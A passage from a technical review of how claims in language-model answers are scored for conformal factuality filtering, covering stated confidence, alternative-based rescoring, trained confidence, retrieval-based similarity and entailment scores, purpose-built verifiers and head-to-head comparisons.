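Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely a claim is to be true. It is available even from closed models that return no token probabilities. Its main weakness as a claim score is that models tend to write a few round numbers near the top of the scale, so false claims get the same scores as many true ones and no threshold can separate them.

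### Ways of asking

A typical scoring prompt contains the user's question, one claim and a description of a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of the scale varies. Chen and colleagues define 0.0 as false or poorly supported by a reference text and 1.0 as well supported, but don't define the values in between. In their prompt for biographies, Emmenegger and colleagues reserve 1 for obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and ask for intermediate values when the scorer is unsure.

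Scoring claims one at a time takes one query per claim, so a biography with 27 claims needs 27 queries, or 135 if the developer averages five responses for each. A model can also rate a whole list of claims in one query, or add ratings while it writes the answer, which takes only a few extra tokens.

A different model can score the claims than the one that wrote the answer. Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sentences written by Llama-3.3-70B. They also gave GPT-4o the earlier sentences of the answer and told it to assume they were correct. This makes sense for steps in a mathematical solution, but it is risky in a filter that judges each claim separately, because an error that is consistent with an earlier error may get a high score.

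### A tie at 0.95

Suppose a developer has 19 calibration answers with ten claims each, and the scorer gives every claim one of three values.

| Stated confidence | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 38 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 111 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 8 |

The three false claims scored 0.95 are in three different answers, and the other eight false claims are spread over some of the remaining answers. With α = 0.1, τ is the 18th smallest safe threshold. The safe thresholds of the three answers with a false claim at 0.95 rank 17th to 19th, so τ is 0.95 and the filter deletes every claim with that score. This removes three false claims and 111 true ones, and only 21% of all true claims survive the filter.

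With α = 0.2, τ drops to 0.80 and the filter keeps 83% of the true claims. No value of α keeps a share between 21% and 83%. The score's AUROC of 0.81 doesn't reveal this problem because AUROC counts each tied pair as half right. Breaking the ties with random noise would keep about half of the 111 true claims on average.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this bunching "confidence saturation" and measure it by the share of answer pairs with different scores. They use "verbalized confidence" for both written numbers and the self-evaluation probability, but they used the probability for this measurement. When Qwen3-8B judged its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, only 67% of pairs had different scores, and the rest were tied. The strictest threshold that accepted any answers still accepted about a quarter of the wrong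 ones.

If false claims in long answers tied for the highest score as often, a conformal filter with a 90% target could delete everything.

### Prompt wording

Chen and colleagues tested 16 versions of their scoring prompt inside a conformal filter. The versions combined four choices: a number or a true/false verdict, one response or the average of five, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and with or without highlighting the evidence in the reference text. On biographies with a 90% target, numbers consistently outperformed true/false verdicts, and averaging five responses also helped. Step-by-step reasoning and highlighting did not reliably help. The advantage of numbers was larger on mathematics problems.

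Both of the helpful choices increase the number of possible scores.

| Format | One response | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 2 | 6 |
| Number with one decimal | 11 | 51 |
| Number with two decimals | 101 | 501 |

A single true/false verdict is especially bad for a filter, because every false claim marked "true" ties for the top score.

Models use far fewer confidence values than the format allows, but averaging the values from several responses still helps. If a model only writes 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, one response gives three possible scores, and the average of five gives eleven. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance, but both lower variance and the finer range of scores may contribute. Averaging doesn't help with a false claim that gets 0.95 all five times.

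The scorer had a reference text in all of these tests, so its confidence score partly measured how well the text supported the claim. That may be why step-by-step reasoning added little on biographies, where checking a claim mostly means finding the right sentence. The result might be different for a scorer without a reference text.

### Larger scorers

Using a larger model to score claims did not reliably help either. Chen and colleagues generated all the answers with GPT-5-nano and varied the model that scored the claims.

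| Scorer family | Parameters | Effect of using a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.x | 1 to 8 billion | Higher power and sufficient correctness |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million to 1.7 billion | No consistent pattern |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 32 billion | Worse results, with the smallest model sometimes best |
| gpt-oss | 20 and 120 billion | No consistent gain |

The first three rows describe biographies at a 90% target. The gpt-oss comparison used sufficient correctness at a 95% target on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries. At that target, the smallest Qwen3 model also did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every score tested on biographies had little power at high targets, making it hard to tell a better scorer from a worse one. GPT-5-nano also supplied the labels, and its mistakes limit any scorer's measured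 performance.

For models of this size, a developer should still test a small scorer before paying for a large one, since the filter calls the scorer for every claim. The experiment didn't include scorers as strong as the best models of 2026.

Emmenegger and colleagues also found small differences between scorers. On biographies, they compared GPT-4o's written ratings with a score computed from the token probabilities of its one-letter verdicts. Both met the coverage targets. In a filter like Mohri and Hashimoto's, using the token probabilities left slightly more of the non-empty answers free of errors at high targets. On mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini only slightly changed how useful the output was.

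### Comparing a claim with its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute part of the overconfidence to what they call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, putting a claim in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in that claim. In their example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

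Their method, DINCO, uses this inconsistency as a warning sign. The model generates alternatives to a claim, then rates the claim and each alternative in separate queries. Separate queries matter because a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. The claim's confidence f(c) is then divided by the total:

s(c) = f(c) / max(1, f(c) + w₁f(d₁) + … + wₖf(dₖ))

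Here d₁, …, dₖ are the alternatives. A natural language inference model sets the weights w, which are low for alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the claim. For instance, "born in Seoul" should not count against "born in 1980".

The next table shows how this could separate three claims tied at 0.95.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Weighted total for alternatives | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
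| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.25 |

The divisor differs from claim to claim, so the method can change the order of the claims, as filtering requires. But it can't catch a false claim that the model consistently rates as true. If a model gives a false claim a confidence of 0.95 and rejects every alternative, the score stays at 0.95.

The full method averages this score with agreement across sampled answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on claims in biographies, using the self-evaluation probability as the confidence. The table gives the AUROC.

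| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation probability | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Divided by the total for alternatives | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| DINCO (average of the previous two rows) | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Comparing alternatives clearly improves the self-evaluation probability, but the combined score, DINCO, ranks claims no better than agreement alone. DINCO is better calibrated. For Qwen3-8B, its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct claims) was 0.08, compared with 0.16 for agreement. Better calibration alone does not improve a conformal filter.

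A filter might benefit more from the reduction in ties. On the trivia questions, DINCO gave different scores to 99.8% of pairs, compared with 73% for agreement across ten samples and 83% for agreement across 100. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested calibration and ranking but not a conformal filter, so it is unclear how much more text a filter would keep with the finer scores.

The results were worse when the model wrote its confidence as a number. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, this version of DINCO had an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement across samples reached 0.75 for both, so sampling alone ranked answers better for a closed model without token probabilities.

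### Training a model to state its confidence

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, instead used reinforcement learning to train models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with evidence and rates its accuracy f, and the training rewards a confidence c that matches it. With both values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward is

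f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

For a completely false sentence, f is 0. The penalty is then 0.11 for a confidence of 0.1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.9, so confident errors receive by far the largest penalty.

They tried this reward with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The two outputs in each pair contained the same sentences, but the better one had the fact-checked scores and the worse one had random wrong scores.

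The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, which were not in the training data. Every method scored the same fixed text, so differences in writing do not affect the comparison. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without training | 0.11 | 0.212 |
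| Self-evaluation probability | 0.17 | 0.197 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.59 | 0.203 |
| LUQ, a stronger sampling method | 0.64 | 0.200 |
| LoVEC with GRPO | 0.65 | 0.085 |
| LoVEC with DPO | 0.66 | 0.090 |

Training improved stated confidence from nearly useless to about as good as the best sampling method. Getting the trained model's stated confidence was about 20 times faster than running LUQ, because the model writes the answer and the scores in one pass. Combining the DPO version with LUQ raised the correlation by about another 0.05 on average, so the two signals are partly independent.

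Zhang and colleagues measured calibration and ranking, again without a conformal filter. Their scores would cause trouble in such a filter because they take only eleven possible values and each score applies to a whole sentence. If a sentence gives someone's birthplace, birth year and profession, all three claims get the same score, and one false claim can cause the filter to delete the other two.

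Token probabilities might reduce the ties. In two examples that Zhang and colleagues examined, the probabilities that the GRPO-trained model gave the eleven numbers generally fell with distance from the one it wrote. A developer could therefore average all eleven, weighted by their probabilities, to get a much finer score.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to rate their confidence in individual claims. In their method, CURE, the model first reasons about what it is unsure of, then lists separate claims with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each, and finally writes the answer from the list.

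The method trains confidence and accuracy separately. After the model learns the format, DPO trains it to prefer outputs with corrected confidence values over outputs with the same claims and the original values. GRPO then rewards true claims, but this reward does not apply to the tokens that express confidence.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, but the stated confidences then bunched to an extreme degree, with about 95% above 0.9. As more claims became true, the model could earn most of the reward by being confident about everything. On FactBench, a set of varied user questions, the AUROC was at most 0.62 with joint training and 0.67 with separate stages.

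The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares CURE with L2RF, a method that trains for factual answers without asking for confidence, and with the original model, whose confidence came from token probabilities.

| Test | True claims, L2RF | True claims, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77% | 84% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
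| Biographies | 47% | 66% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

CURE made the answers more accurate in all three tests, but on biographies it did not rank claims better than the original model's token probabilities did. Its calibration error on biographies was also worse, at 0.19 versus 0.12. The training may encourage ties, because the instructions for correcting confidence values call for a value above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.

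Liu and Wang delete claims below a confidence threshold that the user sets by hand, so their filter has no error guarantee. A developer could calibrate a conformal threshold instead, using new labeled answers from the trained model. More accurate answers should lower that threshold. On biographies, however, a third of the claims are still false and the confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.68, so a strict filter would probably delete most of the text.

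## What is gained by checking claims against retrieved text or with a trained verifier?

A model that rates claims from memory can repeat the mistake that produced a false claim. A support score avoids this by measuring how well a text from outside the model backs the claim. A user may supply the text, or the system may find it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The same passages can then be used to score the claims.

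The two main kinds of support score are similarity scores, which measure whether a passage and a claim are about the same thing, and entailment scores, which estimate whether the passage implies the claim.

### Similarity scores

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, proposed a similarity score for a system called Conformal-RAG. An embedding model turns the question, the claims and the passages into vectors, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, written sim, measures how closely their directions match. For a question x, a claim c and retrieved passages d₁, …, dₘ, the score is

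R(c) = max(0, sim(x, d₁) × sim(c, d₁), …, sim(x, dₘ) × sim(c, dₘ)).

The formula multiplies each passage's relevance to the question by its closeness to the claim, then takes the highest product.

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie's early life, and the search returns two passages. Passage 1 describes her childhood and has a relevance of 0.80. Passage 2 covers the history of Warsaw and has a relevance of 0.40. Both relevance values are invented for illustration.

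| Claim | Closeness to passage 1 | Closeness to passage 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 (true) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876 (false) | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59 |
| Warsaw was then under Russian rule (true) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 |

The false birth year scores almost as high as the true one because both sentences are about Curie's birth and differ only in the order of two digits. A threshold high enough to remove the false claim would also remove the true claim about Russian rule, even though passage 2 supports it well. That claim scores low because passage 2 has little to do with the question.

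Feng and colleagues see the score's preference for relevant claims as an advantage. In one example, a user asks how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The claim that there is no exact waiting time scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it. A claim that a small amount of alcohol is usually safe with the drug, which the answer attributed to the UK's National Health Service, scored 0.472 and was kept. They describe the deleted claim as true but irrelevant. But someone who asks "how soon" might well want to know that there is no exact answer. Deleting a true claim also lowers power, even if the claim is irrelevant.

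In Feng and colleagues' main result, on biographies with an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims, while a filter that relied only on GPT-4o's own knowledge removed 86.8%. But the two systems differ in more than their scores, because retrieval also improves the answers being filtered. Feng and colleagues observe that in many cases the filter could keep essentially all claims because the RAG system produced few false ones. When enough unfiltered answers are free of errors to meet the target, even a filter that uses random scores removes almost nothing.

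### Entailment scores

The two birth years are much easier to tell apart for a natural language inference model, which should find that passage 1 implies 1867 and contradicts 1876. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to turn such a model's output into a claim score:

- Document-level entailment compares the claim with the whole reference text at once.
- Average entailment compares the claim with each sentence, ignores the sentences that neither support nor contradict it, and averages the rest.
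- Conservative entailment marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it. It marks a claim as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.

Suppose the text contains three sentences: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", "Her sister Bronisława was born in 1865" and "Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903". The first sentence supports the claim that Curie was born in 1867. If the model wrongly classifies the second as contradicting it, the average falls to about halfway between support and contradiction, and the conservative form treats the true claim as contradicted.

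The conservative form is more likely to make this mistake with long texts. If the model wrongly finds a contradiction in 1% of sentences, independently, a true claim has a 61% chance of avoiding any false alarm in a text of 50 sentences, but only a 13% chance in one of 200. The conservative form also has few possible outcomes, which leads to ties.

Comparing one sentence at a time can also miss support that is spread over several sentences. The claim that Curie won a Nobel Prize in her thirties follows from the first and third sentences together, but neither implies it alone. A document-level model can combine them if the text fits within its input limit and its training included examples that require combining sentences.

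### Purpose-built verifiers

General inference models often aren't trained to check sentences against documents. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang and colleagues trained small models specifically for this task, using about 14,000 difficult examples they created with GPT-4 and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

One of the two methods for creating training data starts from a claim and splits it into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together, then writes a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produces a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. A model trained on both documents has to check every fact instead of relying on shared words. The other method starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and checks which facts still have support.

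The resulting verifier scores each document-claim pair from 0 to 1, and a claim checked against several documents gets the highest of its scores. Tang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A verifier that gives every claim the same verdict gets 50%.

On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels, a trained verifier with 770 million parameters averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with the verifier and $107 with GPT-4. Scores varied widely between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, both models scored only 59%.

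Newer verifiers build on this work. *FactCG* (2025) adds training examples whose claims require linking several pieces of evidence. Leaving out these examples lowered the average score of one of its models by 1.85 points. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a verifier with eight billion parameters that explains each verdict, and reports better results than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. Without the explanation step, its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell from 78.1% to 57.5%. The table compares the model with a larger MiniCheck model on three tests, including SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and GSMClaims, which contains claims that require arithmetic. The GSMClaims column gives ordinary accuracy, for which guessing also yields about 50%.

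| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1% | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2% | 66.4% | 61.0% |

MiniCheck-7B performed at chance on SciFact, and neither general verifier did much better than guessing on arithmetic. The science version had about 1,000 extra training examples from SciFact and GSMClaims, so its gains on those datasets show that training on the same kind of claim helps.

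Other tests confirm that the type of claim matters. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares MiniCheck with large models on eleven datasets from LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on five, lower on five and the same on one. But in *PremiseCheck* (2026), which covers factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, two off-the-shelf MiniCheck models had AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.57. The verifier introduced in *DeepFact* (2026) reached 83.4% accuracy on claims from long research reports, 24.9 points above the best traditional fact-checker.

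These benchmarks mostly evaluate verdicts at a single cutoff, so they provide little information about how claims are ordered near the top of the ranking, and that order sets a conformal threshold. Tang and colleagues note that most fact-checkers return scores near the ends of the range. A false claim that the verifier wrongly accepts may therefore score as high as the best true claims.

Suppose a verifier only answers yes or no and wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, independently. If every answer has three false claims, 27% of answers contain a false claim with the top score. A filter meant to keep 90% of answers free of false claims would then have to delete every claim. ThinknCheck ends with a yes-or-no verdict, so a developer would need to derive a finer score, for example by averaging the verdicts from several runs.

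An off-the-shelf verifier satisfies the requirement that the score be fixed before calibration. The developer only has to check that the verifier wasn't trained on the calibration answers. ThinknCheck, for instance, was trained on the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, so those examples would be a poor choice for calibrating a filter that uses it.

### What the reference text adds

Chen and colleagues tested what a language-model scorer gains from evidence. GPT-5-nano wrote all the answers with access to a reference text, and a smaller open model rated the claims either with or without that text. Unlike the Conformal-RAG comparison, this design keeps answer quality the same in both conditions.

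When Qwen3-4B scored claims on mathematics problems, access to the retrieved text raised power at every target and left fewer answers empty at high targets. Gains were similar on biographies and search queries, and with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They were smaller with SmolLM2-1.7B, perhaps because small models make less use of a long text.

The prompts also differed because only a scorer with the text could quote supporting evidence from it. But highlighting evidence gave no reliable benefit in separate tests of prompt wording, so the gain more likely came from access to the text.

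### Small entailment models and computation

An entailment model compares a claim with a text, so a fair comparison is with a language-model scorer that also has the text. Chen and colleagues found that document-level entailment matched or outperformed the language models' stated confidence on biographies, but all the scores had low power at high targets.

On mathematics problems, stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. This is plausible because the reference text was background material that GPT-5-nano had written for each problem, and a scorer had to apply that material to check a step in the solution, while a biography often states a fact outright. Document-level entailment still gave better sufficient correctness with some models.

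Chen and colleagues describe the entailment models as requiring over 100 times fewer operations, but their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens show that the saving depends on what the models are compared with.

| Scorer | Estimated operations | Multiple of DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (document-level entailment) | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| RoBERTa (sentence-level entailment) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 |
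| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 |

With one response per claim, only DeepSeek-R1 exceeds a factor of 100. Averaging five responses, as many of the experiments do, would raise the factor for gpt-oss-20b to about 90 to 150, depending on whether the software processes the prompt once or five times. An entailment model doesn't generate text, so it may use less compute than estimated. Sentence-level scoring reduces this advantage because it requires a separate comparison for every sentence.

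For biographies and similar factual text, a saving of even 29 times makes a document-level entailment model worth trying first.

Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval in these experiments. They paired each question with a text they considered sufficient to answer it, such as the Wikipedia page of the person being asked about. The results show how well the scores work with good evidence, but a deployed system first has to find that evidence.

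### Searching in several steps

Some questions require multi-hop retrieval, in which one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, a system has to identify the director before it can look up the birthplace. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the similarity score with multi-hop retrieval in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

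Their system searched Wikipedia up to three times per question and collected up to ten passages each time. After each search, a language model rewrote the query using the results, and the process stopped early if a search returned nothing new. The same model then wrote the answer, split it into claims and labeled them. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 60 questions from HotpotQA, 60 from Natural Questions and 60 from TriviaQA.

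In their later study of agentic retrieval, Rehman and Yeh let the model choose after each search whether to search again or answer. They also changed the similarity score to measure each passage's relevance to the query that first found it, rather than to the user's original question as in the multi-hop version.

Measuring a passage's relevance against the follow-up query can greatly change the scores of claims that depend on later searches. Suppose a passage about the director's birthplace has a similarity of 0.35 to the original question about the film, 0.85 to the follow-up query about the director, and 0.80 to the claim. The multi-hop score is 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, and the agentic score is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. However, if the model follows up on the wrong director, the passages it finds also get a high relevance.

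The table shows the percentage of claims that survived at the 90% and 95% targets.

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 8 | 41 / 15 | 41 / 28 |
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | 28 / 5 | 20 / 4 | 60 / 31 |
| Agentic, Llama 3.1 8B | 60 / 27 | 34 / 12 | 56 / 39 |
| Agentic, GPT-6 Luna | 62 / 24 | 36 / 11 | 70 / 43 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the agentic system kept more claims on HotpotQA, which has many director-type questions, but fewer on Natural Questions. We can't tell from the studies whether the new score caused either difference, because the searches and answers changed too. Rehman and Yeh did not design the studies as a direct comparison.

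In the multi-hop tests, between 56% and 76% of answers had no unsupported claims before filtering, depending on the model and dataset. After filtering at the 95% target, this share rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But much of this coverage came from empty answers, and the remaining answers were not always more reliable, for example in two of the GPT-4o-mini tests.

| Dataset and target | Answers with any text | Of these, free of unsupported claims | Kept claims that were supported |
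|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 65% | 70% | 87% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 32% | 74% | 88% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 10% | 72% | 82% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48% | 95% | 97% |

On TriviaQA, a higher target made the remaining answers more reliable. On Natural Questions, it removed most of the answers but barely improved the rest, and the share of supported claims was lowest at the strictest target. One would expect this if some unsupported claims were very close to a relevant passage, such as a claim that gives the wrong birth year for Curie. But the evidence is weak, because only about three of the 30 test answers in each split still had any text at the 95% target.

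### Thirty calibration answers

The multi-hop study, like the agentic one, used 30 answers for calibration and 30 for testing, so the threshold at a 95% target is again the largest safe threshold in the calibration set. In about half of the random splits, the calibration set contains the highest-scoring unsupported claim among all 60 answers, and that claim determines the threshold.

Without ties, the expected coverage is 30/31, or 96.8%, which fits the observed range. The long-run coverage for a single calibration set can be lower, with a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of falling below 95% and about a 4% chance of falling below 90%.

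The retention figures at the 95% target therefore reflect both this score and the very small calibration set. With 39 calibration answers, the threshold would be the second-largest value, and with 199, the tenth-largest. A larger set would make the threshold depend less on one extreme claim, but would not necessarily lower it.

Retention can look much higher when the guarantee limits the share of accepted claims that are false, rather than applying to whole answers. With this type of guarantee, *CiteGuard* reports keeping 86% to 92% of supported claims while reducing the false share from about 30% to below 10%.

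### When the evidence is incomplete or wrong

A support score can reject a true claim because the retrieved text doesn't mention it, or accept a false claim because the text supports it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, criticize methods that confuse factuality, meaning that a claim is true, with faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved text supports it.

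| | The text supports the claim | The text doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | High score, as it should be | Low score, and the filter loses a true claim |
| The claim is false | High score, because the text is wrong or outdated | Low score, as it should be |

The labeling instructions that Chen and colleagues used include an example of a true claim that should be labeled "false" because the reference text does not support it. The claim is that Michael Scott, a character in the television series *The Office*, founded the Michael Scott Paper Company. He does so in the series, but the reference text mentions only his job at another company. With labels like these, the conformal guarantee limits unsupported claims rather than false ones. The score also looks better than it would against independent labels, because it depends on the same text as the labels.

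If the search finds nothing useful, nearly every claim in an answer may score low. The guarantee still holds if searches fail equally often in the calibration set. But the user gets an empty answer even when the model answered correctly from memory, and lowering the threshold for all questions would let through false claims in other answers. Rehman and Yeh probably understate the problem, because they selected test questions whose evidence was in their document collection.

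Wrong or outdated documents are more dangerous because false claims that match them get high scores. For example, an old company profile fully supports the claim that a former chief executive still runs the company. Labelers who use current information will mark the claim false, which may raise the threshold. If they rely on the same old profile, they will mark it true, and measured coverage will stay at the target even though readers get outdated information.

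A similar error occurs when the search returns a page about a different person with the same name. An entailment model that receives only the page and the claim may be unable to detect the mix-up. The similarity score also takes the user's question into account, but a matching name can still make the wrong page look relevant.

Scoring a claim by its single best passage works poorly when the claim needs several passages. One passage may name a film's director and another may say that the director was born in Lyon, but neither alone implies that the film's director was born in Lyon. Tang and colleagues assume that one document is enough to support each claim. They suggest joining documents into one input when it isn't, but none of their test datasets required this, so their results don't show how well it works. Splitting the answer into smaller claims can also help, because each fact might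 then have its own supporting passage.

Changing the retrieval system after calibration can also invalidate the threshold, because a new search method or an updated document collection changes the scores even if the questions and the language model stay the same. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, where they used conformal prediction to choose passages instead of claims. Their selection improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but its guarantee did not hold in general, because whether the examples were exchangeable depended on the retriever's setup.

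## Which score keeps the most claims when they are tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from experiments on one or two kinds of score. To find out which score keeps the most text, an experiment has to run several of them on the same answers, with the same labels and the same filtering rule. Two studies from 2024 did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models have since replaced both, and the scores may rank differently on current models. Three studies from 2026 are more up to date, but each compares scores from only one or two of the five families.

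### Five scores on GPT-4's answers

Mohri and Hashimoto compared five scores on the 150 GPT-4 answers they had labeled by hand: 50 biographies, 50 answers to search queries from Natural Questions and 50 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They tested every score on the same claims, with the same labels, filtering rule and random noise for breaking ties. They finished labeling before running any experiments, so the results could not influence the labels.

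Random numbers were the lower baseline, and the oracle score, which is computed from the labels, was the upper limit. The other three scores were the frequency score, GPT-4's stated confidence and the order in which the claims appeared.

GPT-4 gave each claim a confidence score while splitting the answer into claims. The prompt defined 1 as an obvious fact and 0 as something very obscure, such as a little-known person's birthday. The score therefore partly measured how obscure a claim was rather than how likely it was to be false. In biographies, obscure claims are often more likely to be false, but a filter that relies on obscurity will also delete true details about little-known people.

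Mohri and Hashimoto measured retention by setting the threshold on 49 answers, filtering the remaining one, and repeating this for every answer. The table shows their approximate results for the frequency score. The last column is a calculated upper limit for a random score at the same coverage, assuming a large calibration set.

| Dataset | Error-free before | Error-free after | Claims kept, frequency score | Claims kept, random score |
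|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | about half | at most 27% |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | about three quarters | at most 40% |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | about nine tenths | at most 40% |

Before filtering, 75% of the biographies contain an error. At 80% coverage, the filter may leave errors in at most 20% of all biographies, which is 27% (20/75) of the flawed ones. A random score can therefore keep each claim with a probability of at most 27%, even if each flawed biography has only one false claim. With three false claims in each, the limit falls to about 10%.

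The frequency score is clearly much better than chance on all three datasets. At α = 0.2, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter did not reach its target just by removing every claim from the difficult ones. The exact gains are less certain because Mohri and Hashimoto give slightly different figures in their introduction, including a rise from 75% to 95% on MATH.

They plot results for the other scores but give retention figures only for frequency. They say both frequency and stated confidence offer a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and retention, and they call the frequency results particularly promising.

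However, Mohri and Hashimoto used stated confidence to break ties in this experiment's frequency score. If the threshold falls among the claims that all five samples support, the filter keeps those with higher stated confidence. The experiment therefore tests the two signals together, with frequency taking priority, and a developer who uses the count alone will probably keep fewer claims.

The order score gives the j-th of n claims a score of n − j, so earlier claims rank higher. It is a useful baseline because it needs no extra computation and there is some reason to expect earlier claims to be more reliable. Biographies often open with the best-known facts, and an early mistake in a mathematical solution can spoil the later steps.

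Two of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples show the limits of an order score. In the biography of Michael Valpy, the birth date comes right after his profession. An order score that removed the date would also remove the later claims about the newspaper, the books and the teaching, all of which the frequency score kept. In the sum of powers of i, the error is in the second term, so an order score that removed it would also remove the correct third term.

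The formula also favors long answers. With a threshold of 9.5, an answer with 20 claims keeps its first ten, while an answer with five claims keeps none, because its first claim scores only 4. Dividing each score by the number of claims in the answer would remove this effect, though the score would still not depend on what the claims say.

The comparison uses too few answers to resolve small differences between scores. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 45th of 49 safe thresholds, so the five answers with the highest-scoring false claims largely determine the result for each dataset.

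### Four scores on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers

Cherian and colleagues used thousands of answers, instead of dozens, to compare frequency, stated confidence, order of appearance and the self-evaluation probability, which they call "log-probability". GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and GPT-4o split them into claims. For medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by checking it against a reference answer. For biographies, a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. Each test used 500 answers, after calibration on 2,354 other answers for the medical questions and 5,338 for the biographies. They repeated the tests on 100 random splits.

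In this comparison, Cherian and colleagues let the promised error probability, α, vary from answer to answer. For the medical questions, they wanted the lowest α that would keep at least 70% of each answer's claims. They ran the filter at 50 values of α on spare data and recorded, for each answer, the lowest value at and above which the filter kept at least 70% of the claims. They then fitted a model to predict α from features such as the length of the prompt and the answer, and limited its predictions to between 0.1 and 0.5. A better score should keep the same share of claims at a lower α, so it should support a stronger guarantee.

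Frequency and the self-evaluation probability appeared to support the strongest guarantees on both the medical answers and the biographies. But on the medical answers, the self-evaluation probability kept markedly fewer claims than the other scores. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the guarantees hard to compare. If one score supports a guarantee of 80% and keeps 45% of the claims, while another supports a guarantee of 65% and keeps 70%, either could be better at a fixed α.

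The low retention may partly come from the flaw described earlier in how the self-evaluation probability was computed, which gives high scores to claims that the model confidently labels false.

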